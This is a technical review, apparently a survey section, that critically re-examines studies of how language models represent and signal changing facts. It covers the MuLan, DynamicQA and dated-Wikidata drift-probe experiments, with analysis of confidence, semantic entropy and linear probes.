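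The median relation has about 2.7 answers per subject in the several-answer group and 2.6 in the mutable group, so the two groups are well matched in this respect. The single-answer relations have 1.0 to 1.3.

The mutable and several-answer relations are less well matched in answer type. Seven of the thirteen mutable relations have a person as the answer, such as a chairperson or a coach, while none of the ten several-answer relations do. Some of MuLan's labels are also debatable. For example, "award received" is labelled as fixed, although living people go on winning awards. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022), a study of which Wikidata content goes out of date, treats awards as a changing property.

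### How much of the confidence gap is lower accuracy?

Fierro and colleagues measured confidence by first-token probability. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 with a version of F1 that measures word overlap with a reference answer. The table gives both measures for the six models, all with seven billion parameters.

| Model | Confidence: single fixed answer | Confidence: several fixed answers | Confidence: mutable | F1: single fixed answer | F1: several fixed answers | F1: mutable |
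|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 24.6 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 59.1 | 50.7 | 26.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 32.1 |
| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 17.3 |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 24.0 |

Llama-2's confidence is 0.27 lower on mutable facts than on single-answer facts. About half of that gap, 0.14, also appears between single-answer facts and facts with several answers, which supposedly don't change. For the other models, this share ranges from 36% to 61%. The rest of the gap, which may be a sign of change, is 0.13 for Llama-2 and only 0.04 for Llama-2-Chat.

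Accuracy falls too, and much more steeply. As with the EverGreenQA questions, more wrong answers alone could lower the average confidence. Suppose a model's average confidence is $c_{\text{right}}$ on right answers and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ on wrong ones, in both groups. If its accuracy is $a_N$ on several-answer facts and $a_M$ on mutable ones, the gap in confidence is

$$\Delta c = (a_N - a_M)\,(c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

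With F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, the first factor is 0.24 for Llama-2 and 0.19 for Llama-2-Chat. Lower accuracy could therefore explain the whole gap if confidence were 0.54 higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Llama-2, or 0.21 higher in Llama-2-Chat. Fierro and colleagues plotted confidence against F1 and found only a slight trend. They call the difference in confidence between the worst and best answers "not huge". If that difference were 0.2, for example, accuracy would explain nearly all of Llama-2-Chat's gap but only 0.05 of Llama-2's 0.13. Their plots pool all three groups, so they don't show whether models are less confident about mutable facts they get right.

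The F1 scores are also flawed because they can count a stale answer as correct. The reference answers for mutable facts include past answers, and a model is scored against whichever reference its answer matches best. For example, the references for Rafael Nadal's head coach include Toni Nadal, Carlos Moyá and Francisco Roig, and a model gets full marks for naming any of them. The low scores on mutable facts are therefore not evidence of staleness.

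Wikidata also lacks many past answers, which pushes the scores in the other direction. When the researchers dropped the mutable queries with only one listed answer, Llama-2-Chat's F1 rose from 32.1 to 40.8. They say the general pattern remained.

The kind of answer a query asks for seems to matter a lot. In the scores for individual relations, Llama-2 averages 13 on the seven mutable relations that ask for a person. On the other six, such as employer and record label, it averages 42, much closer to the 51 of the several-answer group. Naming an organisation's chairperson is hard because the name could be almost anything, whereas a question about someone's native language has few plausible answers. This difference could easily lower the first-token probability too. The paper gives no confidence scores for individual relations, so we can't check how much of the confidence gap would remain if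 all the answers were of the same kind.

The mutable facts are also about less well-known subjects, which have Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 87 for the single-answer group and 103 for the several-answer group. Since models learn less about subjects with less text written about them, some of the low confidence probably comes from missing knowledge rather than competing answers.

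Even taken at face value, Llama-2's confidence gap of 0.13 would make a weak detector. Fierro and colleagues do not report how widely confidence varies within each group. If confidence in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for a score between 0 and 1, the AUROC for separating mutable from several-answer facts would be about 0.62 for Llama-2 and 0.54 for Llama-2-Chat. The EverGreenQA correlations correspond to AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70.

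### Mutability in the hidden states

Fierro and colleagues found a much clearer signal inside the models. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the numbers in a model's last layer after it had read a complete fact. They trained one probe to separate mutable facts from single-answer facts, and another to separate mutable facts from several-answer facts. Each probe learned from six relations, three mutable and three fixed, and was tested on others. For example, a probe trained on facts about head coaches and heads of government had to classify facts about sports teams and record labels.

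Accuracy was mostly between 0.85 and 0.89 against the single-answer group. It ranged from 0.74 for Llama-2-Chat to 0.88 for Alpaca against the several-answer group.

A probe can score well by picking up something other than mutability, so the researchers ran three checks. The first replaced the real labels with ones assigned to each relation at random. They then measured how many bits it would take to transmit the training labels if a probe predicted each new batch from the earlier ones. Without any prediction, the 6,230 labels take 6,230 bits. In the comparison with single-answer facts, Llama-2's probe cut this to 537 bits for the real labels but only to 4,722 for the random ones, so mutability is much easier to read from the model than an arbitrary division of the relations. The contrast was weaker for Alpaca in the comparison with several-answer facts, with 453 bits for the real labels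 and 901 for the random ones. With only six relations to label, the random assignment may have been easy to predict by chance.

To check the effect of wording, they trained a classifier on only the words of the sentence templates. Its accuracy was 0.64 against the single-answer group and 0.60 against the several-answer group, well below that of most of the probes.

MuLan also divided the test facts into ten bins by how well known their subjects were. One of the lower bins contained 964 single-answer facts and 840 mutable ones. A rule that called every little-known fact mutable would be right for about 46% of these. The probes were right for about 85% to 95%, so how well known the subjects were can't explain their accuracy.

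None of the three checks accounts for the type of answer. The probe's input was the whole fact, including the object, so it could have learned to recognise people's names. Four of the eight mutable relations in the test have a person as the answer, while hardly any of the fixed ones do. A probe that detected only names would score about 0.7 in either comparison, which is above the wording baseline and close to Llama-2-Chat's 0.74. Most of the probes scored considerably higher.

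*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) provides separate evidence that models represent time. It measured the probability 18 models gave to an answer when the prompt named a date. The five best models generally distinguished correct from incorrect statements, with win rates from 72% to 83%, and even models with fewer than 500 million parameters did better than chance. Models gave more probability to years that partly overlapped with the period when a fact was true than to years that were wrong.

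So models seem to have learned which kinds of fact change, and roughly when particular facts held. This knowledge may add little uncertainty to their answers. A model can encode that clubs replace their coaches and still give one coach's name a high probability. A probe for mutability doesn't detect drift either, since it can recognise a question about a coach without any information about whether the coach has changed since training.

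### Edit counts as a label

DynamicQA labels individual facts instead of relations. Marjanović and colleagues started with PopularQA, a collection of 14,000 questions about subjects of Wikipedia articles. For each question, they counted the edits to the matching Wikidata entry. They labelled 2,495 facts with more than one edit "temporal" and drew 2,500 "static" facts from those with no edits. The most edited fact had 23 edits. They also built 694 "disputable" questions from Wikipedia passages that editors had repeatedly changed back and forth, so this label reflects disagreement instead of the passage of time.

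In this design, temporal and static facts come from the same 16 relations, and each relation has only one question template. Two questions about film directors, one temporal and one static, differ only in the film. A difference in uncertainty between the groups is therefore less likely than in MuLan to come from the wording or the kind of answer.

The prediction that changing facts have higher semantic entropy applies to this dataset only if the edits record changes in the world. A fact with many edits would then have had many answers over the years, and the model would have learned several of them.

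Marjanović and colleagues tested this on three seven-billion-parameter models, using ten answers per question. The next table compares their averages with those from a reproduction by Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. All values are for questions without supporting text in the prompt.

| Model | Static, original | Temporal, original | Static, reproduction | Temporal, reproduction |
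|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 17.71 | 17.35 | 15.16 | 17.31 |
| Mistral Instruct | 11.49 | 11.74 | 11.15 | 11.32 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.39 | 11.04 |

In the original experiment, entropy was 2% lower for temporal facts in Llama-2-Chat, 2% higher in Mistral and 6% higher in Qwen2. The paper reports a correlation of −0.27 between edit counts and a different score, which measures how far a passage in the prompt shifts the model's answers, but it does not report one between edit counts and semantic entropy. From plots of the data, Marjanović and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy does not indicate temporality. In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025), Augenstein, one of the DynamicQA researchers, calls for new measures of conflict within a model's memory.

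The size of the DynamicQA values is a reason for caution. Ordinary semantic entropy over ten answers can't exceed $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The DynamicQA formula gives much larger numbers because it averages $-\log p$ over the groups of answers and computes $p$ from the raw probabilities of whole answers. A value of 17 means that a typical group has a probability of about one in 24 million. The score rises with every additional token. The prompt asked for one word, but the models could produce up to 20 tokens, so slightly wordier answers could hide a small difference between fact types or create one. For the same reason, Llama-2-Chat's higher values don't show that it has more conflicting knowledge than the other models.

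### Each method on the other's facts

Dey and colleagues reran both studies and then applied methods from each to the other's facts. They mainly wanted to explain why changing facts were easier to update with new information in the prompt in MuLan but harder in DynamicQA, and they conclude that the answer depends on the dataset, the evaluation method and the model. Their results on uncertainty, which received less attention, matter more for detecting stale answers.

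On DynamicQA, Dey and colleagues also found no trend of higher semantic entropy for temporal facts, although the temporal average is higher in all three of their models. Mistral's difference is only 0.17, or 1.5%, and neither paper gives error margins for these averages. Llama-2-Chat has the only large difference, 2.15, but it depends on a static value that fell by 14% between the two studies. With the original static value, the difference has the opposite sign. No other value in the table changed by more than 4%. Dey and colleagues used the original semantic entropy code unmodified and do not explain the drop.

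The reproduction also found that the models didn't know the answers to most of the questions, which is one reason semantic entropy might miss competing answers in this dataset. The released DynamicQA code for measuring accuracy contained an error. When the prompt had no supporting text, the code still compared the model's answers with a deliberately wrong substitute as well as with the right answer. Dey and colleagues corrected this, which raised the scores considerably, but the three models still answered only 17% to 23% of static questions and 12% to 18% of temporal ones correctly. When a model doesn't know a fact, its answers vary whether or not the fact has ever changed, so any effect of competing answers is harder to detect.

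Dey and colleagues measured confidence as first-token probability. They tested four of MuLan's original models on both datasets and added three sizes of Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, which they tested only on MuLan.

| Model | MuLan: single fixed answer | MuLan: several fixed answers | MuLan: mutable | DynamicQA: static | DynamicQA: temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
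| Llama-2-Chat | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Falcon | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Falcon Instruct | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 | – | – |

MuLan's pattern held in all seven models, but the absolute values often differed from those in the original study. Llama-2's confidence, for example, was about a third lower for every type of fact.

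The results for Gemma 3 12B show why the control group matters. The model's confidence on mutable facts is 0.10 lower than on single-answer facts, but only 0.01 lower than on several-answer facts. Its first-token probability would therefore hardly help anyone tell mutable facts from several-answer ones, even though its F1 is much lower on mutable facts (25.9, compared with 41.9).

The gap between several-answer and mutable facts shrinks as Gemma gets larger, from 0.13 to 0.08 to 0.01. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and all three are small by the standards of late 2026. If the pattern continued in larger models, first-token confidence would be least useful in the models people rely on.

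On DynamicQA, by contrast, all four models were slightly more confident about temporal facts, by 0.01 to 0.04. Higher accuracy can't explain this for Llama-2 and Falcon, whose F1 scores were three to four points lower on those facts.

This exchange was incomplete because Dey and colleagues report no semantic entropy for MuLan's facts. DynamicQA's failure to find higher entropy therefore applies to only one set of labels, which turn out to be poor. Neither the original studies nor the reproduction tested whether semantic entropy would separate MuLan's mutable facts from those with several answers.

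### What an edit count measures

Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of DynamicQA's 2,495 temporal facts, or 55%, have an edit count of just 2. They say this is only one more than the static facts have, although the original paper gives static facts a count of zero. A single extra edit could easily be a correction or a switch to a synonym. They also point out that some of the 16 relations hardly change. A film's director is normally settled once the film is out, and edits to its Wikidata entry often just clarify which person is meant. Other DynamicQA questions ask for the producer of *Titanic* or the screenwriter of *The Shining*, which are evergreen questions no matter how often people edit the entry.

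Earlier research on Wikidata supports this criticism. Shrinivasan and Razniewski examined the changes made in 2018 to the entry for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Of 27 changes, two reflected real-world events, such as Ronaldo's move to Juventus. Ten added missing older information, and fifteen were corrections, including a change in height from 185 to 185.4 centimetres.

They then sampled 200 changes from the 2020 entries of Premier League footballers, 50 for each of four properties. Only about 10% of the changes reflected real events. The share was only 17% even for a player's team, which changes more often than most facts, and it was zero for the country a player represents.

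The same researchers directly tested whether edit histories can identify changing properties. They called a property changing if editors had altered it at least once for 5% or more of the subjects in a class, such as politicians or companies, and compared the results with their own manual labels. The F1 score, here for classification, ranged from 0 for footballers to 0.48 for music groups. Counting how many values a property has did much better, with scores from 0.70 to 0.91. (The 0.70, for politicians, looks like a misprint, since the precision and recall next to it imply 0.90.) MuLan's labels depend on the type of relation and the number of answers, so they are closer to the value-counting method. Counting values alone can't distinguish a country's neighbours from a club's coaches, so MuLan also needed someone to judge which relations change.

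An entry's edit count can be much higher than the number of real events behind it. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) extracted the changes from Wikidata's entire edit history up to June 2025, covering 31 million entries after excluding scientific articles, astronomical objects and rarely edited entries. The entry with the most revisions, 14,302, was for *The Call of the Wild*, a novel that Jack London published in 1903. The property that lists the book's versions, editions and translations had changed 22,238 times. Cortés and colleagues include real events, quality improvements, vandalism and disagreements between editors among the reasons for edits.

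Bad labels of this kind would hide a real effect. Suppose that a share $\pi_t$ of the facts labelled temporal and a share $\pi_s$ of those labelled static are truly mutable, and that a model's uncertainty depends only on whether a fact is truly mutable. If a measure separates truly mutable from truly evergreen facts with an AUROC of $A$, its AUROC on the flawed labels will be

$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (\pi_t - \pi_s)(A - 0.5).$$

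If one in five temporal facts were truly mutable and none of the static ones were, a measure with an AUROC of 0.70, the best value implied by the EverGreenQA correlations, would score 0.54. The share of mutable facts may be even lower, since the data include relations such as director and screenwriter. DynamicQA's results therefore show mainly that semantic entropy doesn't track Wikidata edits, and are weak evidence that it fails to detect mutable questions.

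Label noise explains why a difference would shrink towards zero, but not why all four models were more confident about temporal facts. One possible explanation is that people are more likely to edit entries about well-known subjects, and training data usually contains more about them, so models may be more familiar with DynamicQA's temporal facts. In MuLan, the mutable facts are about less well-known subjects than the fixed ones. Familiarity alone could therefore raise confidence for changing facts in DynamicQA and lower it in MuLan. Both datasets include a measure of popularity, so researchers could compare confidence on changing and fixed facts about equally popular subjects. Neither the original studies nor the reproduction reports this comparison.

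## Facts that changed after training: the test on dated Wikidata histories

Elbadry and colleagues used the dates in Wikidata on which people and organisations took on and gave up roles to label each fact as drifted or undrifted for a given model. These dates are more informative than edit counts, which do not show whether or when a fact changed. Uncertainty measures barely separated the two kinds of fact, while a probe trained on the drift labels did much better. The researchers conclude that models represent drift separately from uncertainty. However, their counts suggest a more mundane explanation for why the uncertainty measures did poorly, and the probe may benefit from the year in the question.

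### Five kinds of answer

The dataset has 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts, covering four relations whose holders change often: head of government, head coach, chairperson and owner. Each query names a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" The researchers kept only years in which a single holder had the role throughout, so every query has one correct answer. They tested six instruction-tuned models with two to nine billion parameters. The models' training cutoffs run from September 2022 for Llama-2 to June 2024 for Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2.

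The researchers sort answers into five states based on the answer, the role's history and the model's cutoff. Take the question "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026?" Thomas Tuchel coached the club until December 2020, Christophe Galtier from July 2022 to July 2023, and Luis Enrique from then on. The fact has drifted for a model with Llama-2's cutoff, but not for one with a June 2024 cutoff.

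| Answer | Cutoff September 2022 (drifted) | Cutoff June 2024 (undrifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Luis Enrique | correct, but outside the five states | stable-correct |
| Christophe Galtier | obsolete-current | anachronism |
| Thomas Tuchel | stale recall | anachronism |
| someone who never coached the club | confabulation | wrong, but outside the five states |

Llama-2 answered "Tuchel", who had left almost two years before the model's cutoff, so the answer was already out of date when training ended. The name "stale recall" is easy to misread as the failure that people usually associate with a training cutoff. That failure is the obsolete-current answer, where the model names Galtier because he was in office when its data ended.

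Both kinds are less common than confabulation. On drifted facts, Llama-2 gave 190 stale recalls, 165 obsolete-current answers and 864 confabulations. For Qwen 2.5, the counts were 18, 19 and 226. Some confabulations may be misclassified, because the label covers any answer that matches no recorded holder, and Wikidata's histories have gaps.

### Why uncertainty scored near chance

The main comparison uses only query years after each model's cutoff. The table shows how well each score separated drifted from undrifted queries, averaged over the six models.

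| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| Answer length | 0.54 |
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.51 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.51 |
| Margin between the most probable tokens | 0.49 |
| Three probes for correctness or uncertainty | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Drift probe | 0.87 |

One of the three older probes predicts whether a statement is true, and another predicts semantic entropy. The third, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. The training labels seem to matter more than the type of classifier. When the researchers trained the truth probe's classifier on drift labels instead, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to about 0.8.

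Elbadry and colleagues attribute the near-chance scores to drift and uncertainty having different directions in the models' hidden states. But wrong answers on undrifted facts could produce the same scores without that geometry. The models were wrong about most of these facts too. Qwen 2.5 answered 8% of them correctly, and even the best model, Gemma 2 9B, reached only 24%. As on DynamicQA, missing knowledge probably raised uncertainty for both drifted and undrifted facts.

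Suppose that uncertainty depends only on whether an answer matches some recorded holder or looks made up. Then, as with DynamicQA's flawed labels, a measure's margin over 0.5 for detecting drift equals its margin for detecting made-up answers times the amount by which the share of such answers among drifted queries exceeds their share among undrifted ones.

In the paper's counts of answers, the two shares are nearly equal for every model. For example, they are 71% and 80% for Llama-2, 79% and 73% for Mistral, and 86% and 84% for Qwen 2.5. Even a measure that detected made-up answers perfectly would therefore score between 0.46 and 0.53 at detecting drift on the six models.

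This calculation is rough because it covers all query years, not only those after the cutoff, leaves out correct answers on drifted facts, and treats a few odd cases among the undrifted queries as made up. Still, it shows that near-chance scores were likely for models that answered so few queries correctly. A model that answered most undrifted queries correctly would give uncertainty a fairer test, since its mistakes would be concentrated among the drifted facts. The models that people use in late 2026 are probably closer to that level of accuracy, but none of the six comes near it.

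### What an entropy threshold misses

In a second analysis, the researchers looked only at stale recalls. They set an entropy threshold at the 80th percentile and counted the stale recalls below it, which a system that flags only high entropy would miss. They also counted the stale recalls with lower entropy than the model's median stable-correct answer.

| Model | Stale recalls | Missed by the threshold | More confident than the median correct answer |
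|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 190 | 60% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18 | 72% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 53% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 | 68% | 28% |
| Average | | 55% | 31% |

These results are bad for anyone relying on entropy alone, since it misses more than half of the stale recalls. The paper presents them as a failure of entropy, but they also show that entropy carries some information. If it carried none, a threshold at the 80th percentile would miss 80% of stale recalls, and half of them would be more confident than the median correct answer.

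We can convert the second percentage to an AUROC by assuming that confidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for stale recalls and correct answers. Since 69% of stale recalls are less confident than the median correct answer, the two means are $d = 0.50$ standard deviations apart. This gives an AUROC of $\Phi(0.50/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.64, for telling stale recalls from correct answers. That is weak, but clearly better than the 0.53 for drift in general.

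An earlier version of the paper also reports average entropies of 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. The average for stale recalls is almost exactly halfway between the other two, which doesn't fit well with the appendix, which groups stale recalls with correct answers and describes them as perfectly consistent across repeated samples. In nats, an entropy of 1.99 corresponds to a uniform choice among about seven tokens. A model with this much entropy over its first token will rarely give the same answer every time unless the answers differ only in wording or the sampling temperature is very low.

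The threshold analysis leaves out obsolete-current answers, which were right at the cutoff and could behave differently. In stale recall, the model's training text probably included some mentions of a successor, which may compete with the old name and raise the entropy. If a long-serving governor left office only after the cutoff, the training text contained no successor, so the model might name that governor with full confidence.

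### A probe trained on drift

Like MuLan's probes, the drift probe is a linear classifier. As the model starts its answer, the software records the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer, a list of a few thousand numbers, at the position of the first meaningful token. The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability of drift:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

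Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a positive sum means that the probe predicts drift. Training fits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ to the drift labels, with a penalty on the weights' absolute values that pushes many of them to zero. The researchers trained on 80% of the facts and tested on the other 20%, keeping all queries about a fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't score well by memorizing the fact's label. They chose the layer and the penalty strength by cross-validation on the training facts.

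For query years after the cutoff, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 for Llama-2, 0.93 for Mistral, 0.92 for Llama 3.1, 0.83 for Qwen 2.5, 0.80 for the larger Gemma and 0.83 for the smaller. Including all years raised the scores to between 0.94 and 0.98, because the probe can learn from the year that a query about 2014 can hardly concern a change after 2022. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.83 to 0.95 for the post-cutoff years. The current version never uses the test facts to choose a layer, which may explain the small drop.

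The margins of error in the paper, ±0.010 to ±0.015, look too small. Qwen 2.5 has 1,136 queries about years after its cutoff, so its test set has about 230, perhaps 55 of them drifted. A standard approximation for the error of an AUROC gives about ±0.07 for a test of this size, and the earlier version of the paper reported ±0.06. The probe still scores far above chance on every model, but differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

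A model's hidden states could contain signs of an event that happened after its training data ended, because some changes are predictable. Llama-2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. By September 2022, when its data ended, Wolf could not run again and the campaign to succeed him was under way, so the training text had plenty of evidence that this fact would soon change. Teams also generally change coaches more often than owners. A probe that combines such clues would be predicting drift from information available in 2022, much as a well-informed person could have done then.

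Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe to separate stale recalls (names that were once right) from confabulations (invented names), with an average AUROC of 0.96. This could help identify which wrong answers call for an update. But the dataset has only 18 stale recalls for Qwen 2.5, so a 20% test set would contain about four. The probe could also be detecting familiarity with the subject, because a model is more likely to recall a past coach of Paris Saint-Germain than of NK Lokomotiva.

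### Is the signal separate from uncertainty?

The researchers also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty, and first compared them with the drift probe by measuring the angles between the weight vectors. The cosine of the angle is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A probe with mostly zero weights can be nearly perpendicular to another simply because they use different entries of the hidden state, so the researchers retrained all three with a penalty that keeps the weights spread out. The twelve cosines between drift and the other two directions, two for each model, had absolute values of at most 0.09, with a median of 0.025.

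Small cosines are normal in such large spaces, though. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Probes with almost perpendicular weights can also produce related scores. The probes for correctness and uncertainty had cosines of at most 0.15 with each other, but their scores correlated at up to −0.40.

The correlations between scores are better evidence. On the test facts, drift scores correlated with correctness scores at −0.12 to −0.02 and with uncertainty scores at −0.13 to 0.20. These correlations are weak, and those with uncertainty differ in sign between models. A plot for Mistral is harder to reconcile with full separation, because the correctness probe distinguishes drifted from undrifted facts with an AUROC of 0.71. The drift probe reaches 0.99 in the same plot, higher than on new facts, so the plot may include facts used to train the probe.

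Weak pairwise correlations could still hide a combination of correctness and uncertainty that predicts drift. To test this, the researchers removed both directions from the hidden states and trained the drift probe again. If the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ are the two directions, the remaining part of the hidden state is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\perp} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{W})^{-1}\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h}.$$

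The AUROC for drift changed by at most 0.002. Removing ten directions for correctness or for uncertainty, one after another, changed it by little more than 0.01. So the drift probe doesn't depend on the particular directions the other probes found.

This test is lenient, however, because hidden states often carry the same information in many directions, so a new probe can recover what the removal took away. Correctness and uncertainty are clearly related, yet removing the other directions changed the probe results for each by at most 0.008. Removing ten directions revealed the link between correctness and uncertainty in only three of the six models, with changes of up to 0.020.

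The directions did overlap under a cruder method, in which the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of undrifted queries from that of drifted ones, and did the same for correct versus incorrect and uncertain versus certain answers. In all six models, the drift direction pointed partly towards uncertainty, with cosines from 0.09 for Mistral to 0.60 for Llama-2, and partly away from correctness, with cosines from −0.15 to −0.45. A caption in the appendix nevertheless describes drift as perpendicular to uncertainty and correctness under both methods. The researchers attribute the overlap to unfamiliar subjects, which shift all these averages at once, and say that a trained probe learns to ignore the shift. This explanation seems plausible, and it means that drifted queries look more uncertain on average, but a probe can detect drift without using that difference.

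It is unclear whether the models use the drift signal when they answer. The researchers computed a second direction from the difference between stale recalls and correct answers about heads of government. Removing it changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2 and at most 9% in three other models. Adding it lowered the score of the stale name in all five models tested. But this direction has an average cosine of only 0.06 with the drift probe, so the experiment provides little evidence about the signal that the probe detects.

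### Checks on the drift probe

The probe worked within single relations, where it could not score well just by learning that coaches change more often than owners. On queries about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, it scored from 0.81 for owners to 0.93 for heads of government. The researchers also extended the dataset to 18 relations, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.821. Much of what the probe learned therefore carries over to new kinds of fact.

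The probe could also take a shortcut by detecting outdated names in the answer. Both anachronisms and stale recalls name former holders, but only stale recalls concern drifted facts. In every model, the probe gave stale recalls positive average scores and anachronisms negative ones, for example 4.09 and −5.66 in Llama-2.

Changing the wording of the questions had little effect on the probe's performance. The researchers trained the probe on one question format and tested it on four others, including an indirect question and one with corrupted characters. The average AUROC over four models stayed between 0.89 and 0.92. In another test, they removed time markers from the prompts without retraining the probe, and the average fell from 0.919 to 0.881. If the markers included the query year, this result would nearly rule out the possibility that the probe relies on the year as a shortcut. But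 the markers may not have included it, because every query names a year, yet the researchers describe the prompts with time markers as a subset.

The probe works best on facts with a lot of dated text about them. For each fact, the researchers counted how often its holders' names appear close to a year or a word such as "former" or "since" in Dolma, an open text collection used in place of the models' unknown training data. The AUROC was 0.78 in the quarter of test facts with the fewest such mentions, 0.87 and 0.92 in the middle quarters, and 0.95 in the top one. The probe was also weaker on facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.91 on the others, but it still did far better than guessing.

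Developers often give only an approximate cutoff, which could make the labels unreliable. The researchers simulated this on the larger set of 18 relations by discarding every training fact whose label would differ if the cutoff were up to a year earlier or later. That left 71% of the facts, and the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

### Can the query year still help?

The researchers restricted the test to years after the cutoff to stop the probe from using the year. Whether this works depends on how they assigned the labels, and the paper defines drift in two ways.

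In the main text, a fact counts as drifted if the holder at the cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026, the date of the Wikidata snapshot, so all queries about a fact get the same label. In the appendix, a query counts as drifted only if its correct holder took office after the cutoff. Suppose a company replaced its chairperson in mid-2024. For Llama-2, queries about 2023 and 2025 both count as drifted under the main text's definition, but only the query about 2025 does under the appendix's.

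The paper seems to use the appendix rule, because its main text says that drifted queries mostly concern years after the cutoff. This follows directly from the appendix rule but would be odd if the label applied to the fact rather than to the query. Under this rule, the year helps predict the label even after the cutoff, because a later year leaves more time for the fact to change.

If every role changed hands at random, once every four years on average, the query year alone would partly predict whether the holder had changed. For a model with Llama-2's cutoff, the chance that a new holder had taken over by the start of the query year would be 6% for 2023, 27% for 2024, 43% for 2025 and 56% for 2026. The dataset has 374 queries about 2023, 484 about 2024 and 1,136 about 2025 and 2026 combined. If those 1,136 are split evenly between the two years, ranking all the queries by year alone gives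 an AUROC of 0.71. For the models with a June 2024 cutoff, only the 2025 and 2026 queries remain, and the AUROC is 0.64.

The real results are compatible with the probe partly using the query year. The probe scored above 0.91 on the three models with earlier cutoffs, which have three or four query years to distinguish, and 0.80 to 0.83 on the three models with only two query years. But the earlier cutoffs also provide more training queries, so this isn't strong evidence.

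The query year can't explain all of the probe's performance. A simple baseline that combines the year with how often the fact changed in the past scored 0.71, against 0.91 for the probe on the same queries. The easiest way to find out how much the year does explain would be to compute the probe's AUROC separately for each query year, because the year can't help distinguish between queries that share it.

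### The comparison between models

If the probe detects what a particular model has missed, the same question should get a high score in a model that stopped training before the answer changed and a low score in one that stopped after. Elbadry and colleagues tested this on queries whose correct answer was a person who took office between two models' training cutoffs. Both models received the same prompt, and each had its own drift probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher probe score on 97.5% to 99.8% of queries. The researchers take this as proof that the probe detects a model's own knowledge, since the prompts were identical.

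The results seem too good for facts that the probes were not trained on. The comparison of Llama-2 with Qwen 2.5 uses 985 queries, but a 20% test set would hold only about 400 of Llama-2's 1,994 queries about years after its cutoff, or about 700 queries if drawn from the entire dataset. Llama-2 also gave 956 more wrong answers on drifted queries than Qwen 2.5 did, which is close to 985. The 985 queries are therefore probably all those whose label differs between the two models, including the ones used to train the probes. The researchers could avoid this problem by scoring every fact with a probe that was not trained on it, as they did in a later experiment on looking up answers.

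The probes' accuracy on new facts supports the same conclusion. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, centred at equal distances on either side of zero, AUROCs of 0.914 for Llama-2 and 0.827 for Qwen 2.5 imply that Llama-2's score is higher for about 88% of queries. The paper reports 99.2%. A strong correlation between the two models' scores could raise the expected share, but a simpler explanation is that the queries include training facts.

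Scores from separately trained probes are also hard to compare. Adding 2 to every score from Llama-2's probe would not change its AUROC, but it would raise the share of queries on which Llama-2 has the higher score. Balancing the two classes in training makes the probes' zero points roughly comparable, but not their scales.

Even with new facts and matched scales, the design would not isolate the model's knowledge, because the inputs are the same but the probes learned from different labels. Every query in the comparison is correctly labeled "drifted" for the first model and "undrifted" for the second. Two classifiers that saw only the question's text, each trained on one model's labels, could produce the same pattern by learning that changes in 2023 count as drift for one cutoff and not for the other.

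A better test would swap the labels between models, training one probe on Llama-2's hidden states to predict which facts have drifted for Qwen 2.5, and another on Qwen 2.5's hidden states to predict which have drifted for Llama-2. If these probes did as well as the originals, the hidden states would contain general information about roles and dates, not information about which facts changed after each model's training.

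### When the model has learned the newer answer

No independent group seems to have repeated the drift experiment yet. The current version of the paper dates from December 2026. Other studies are relevant to stale recalls, though, because those answers were replaced before the cutoff and the model may have learned the newer ones.

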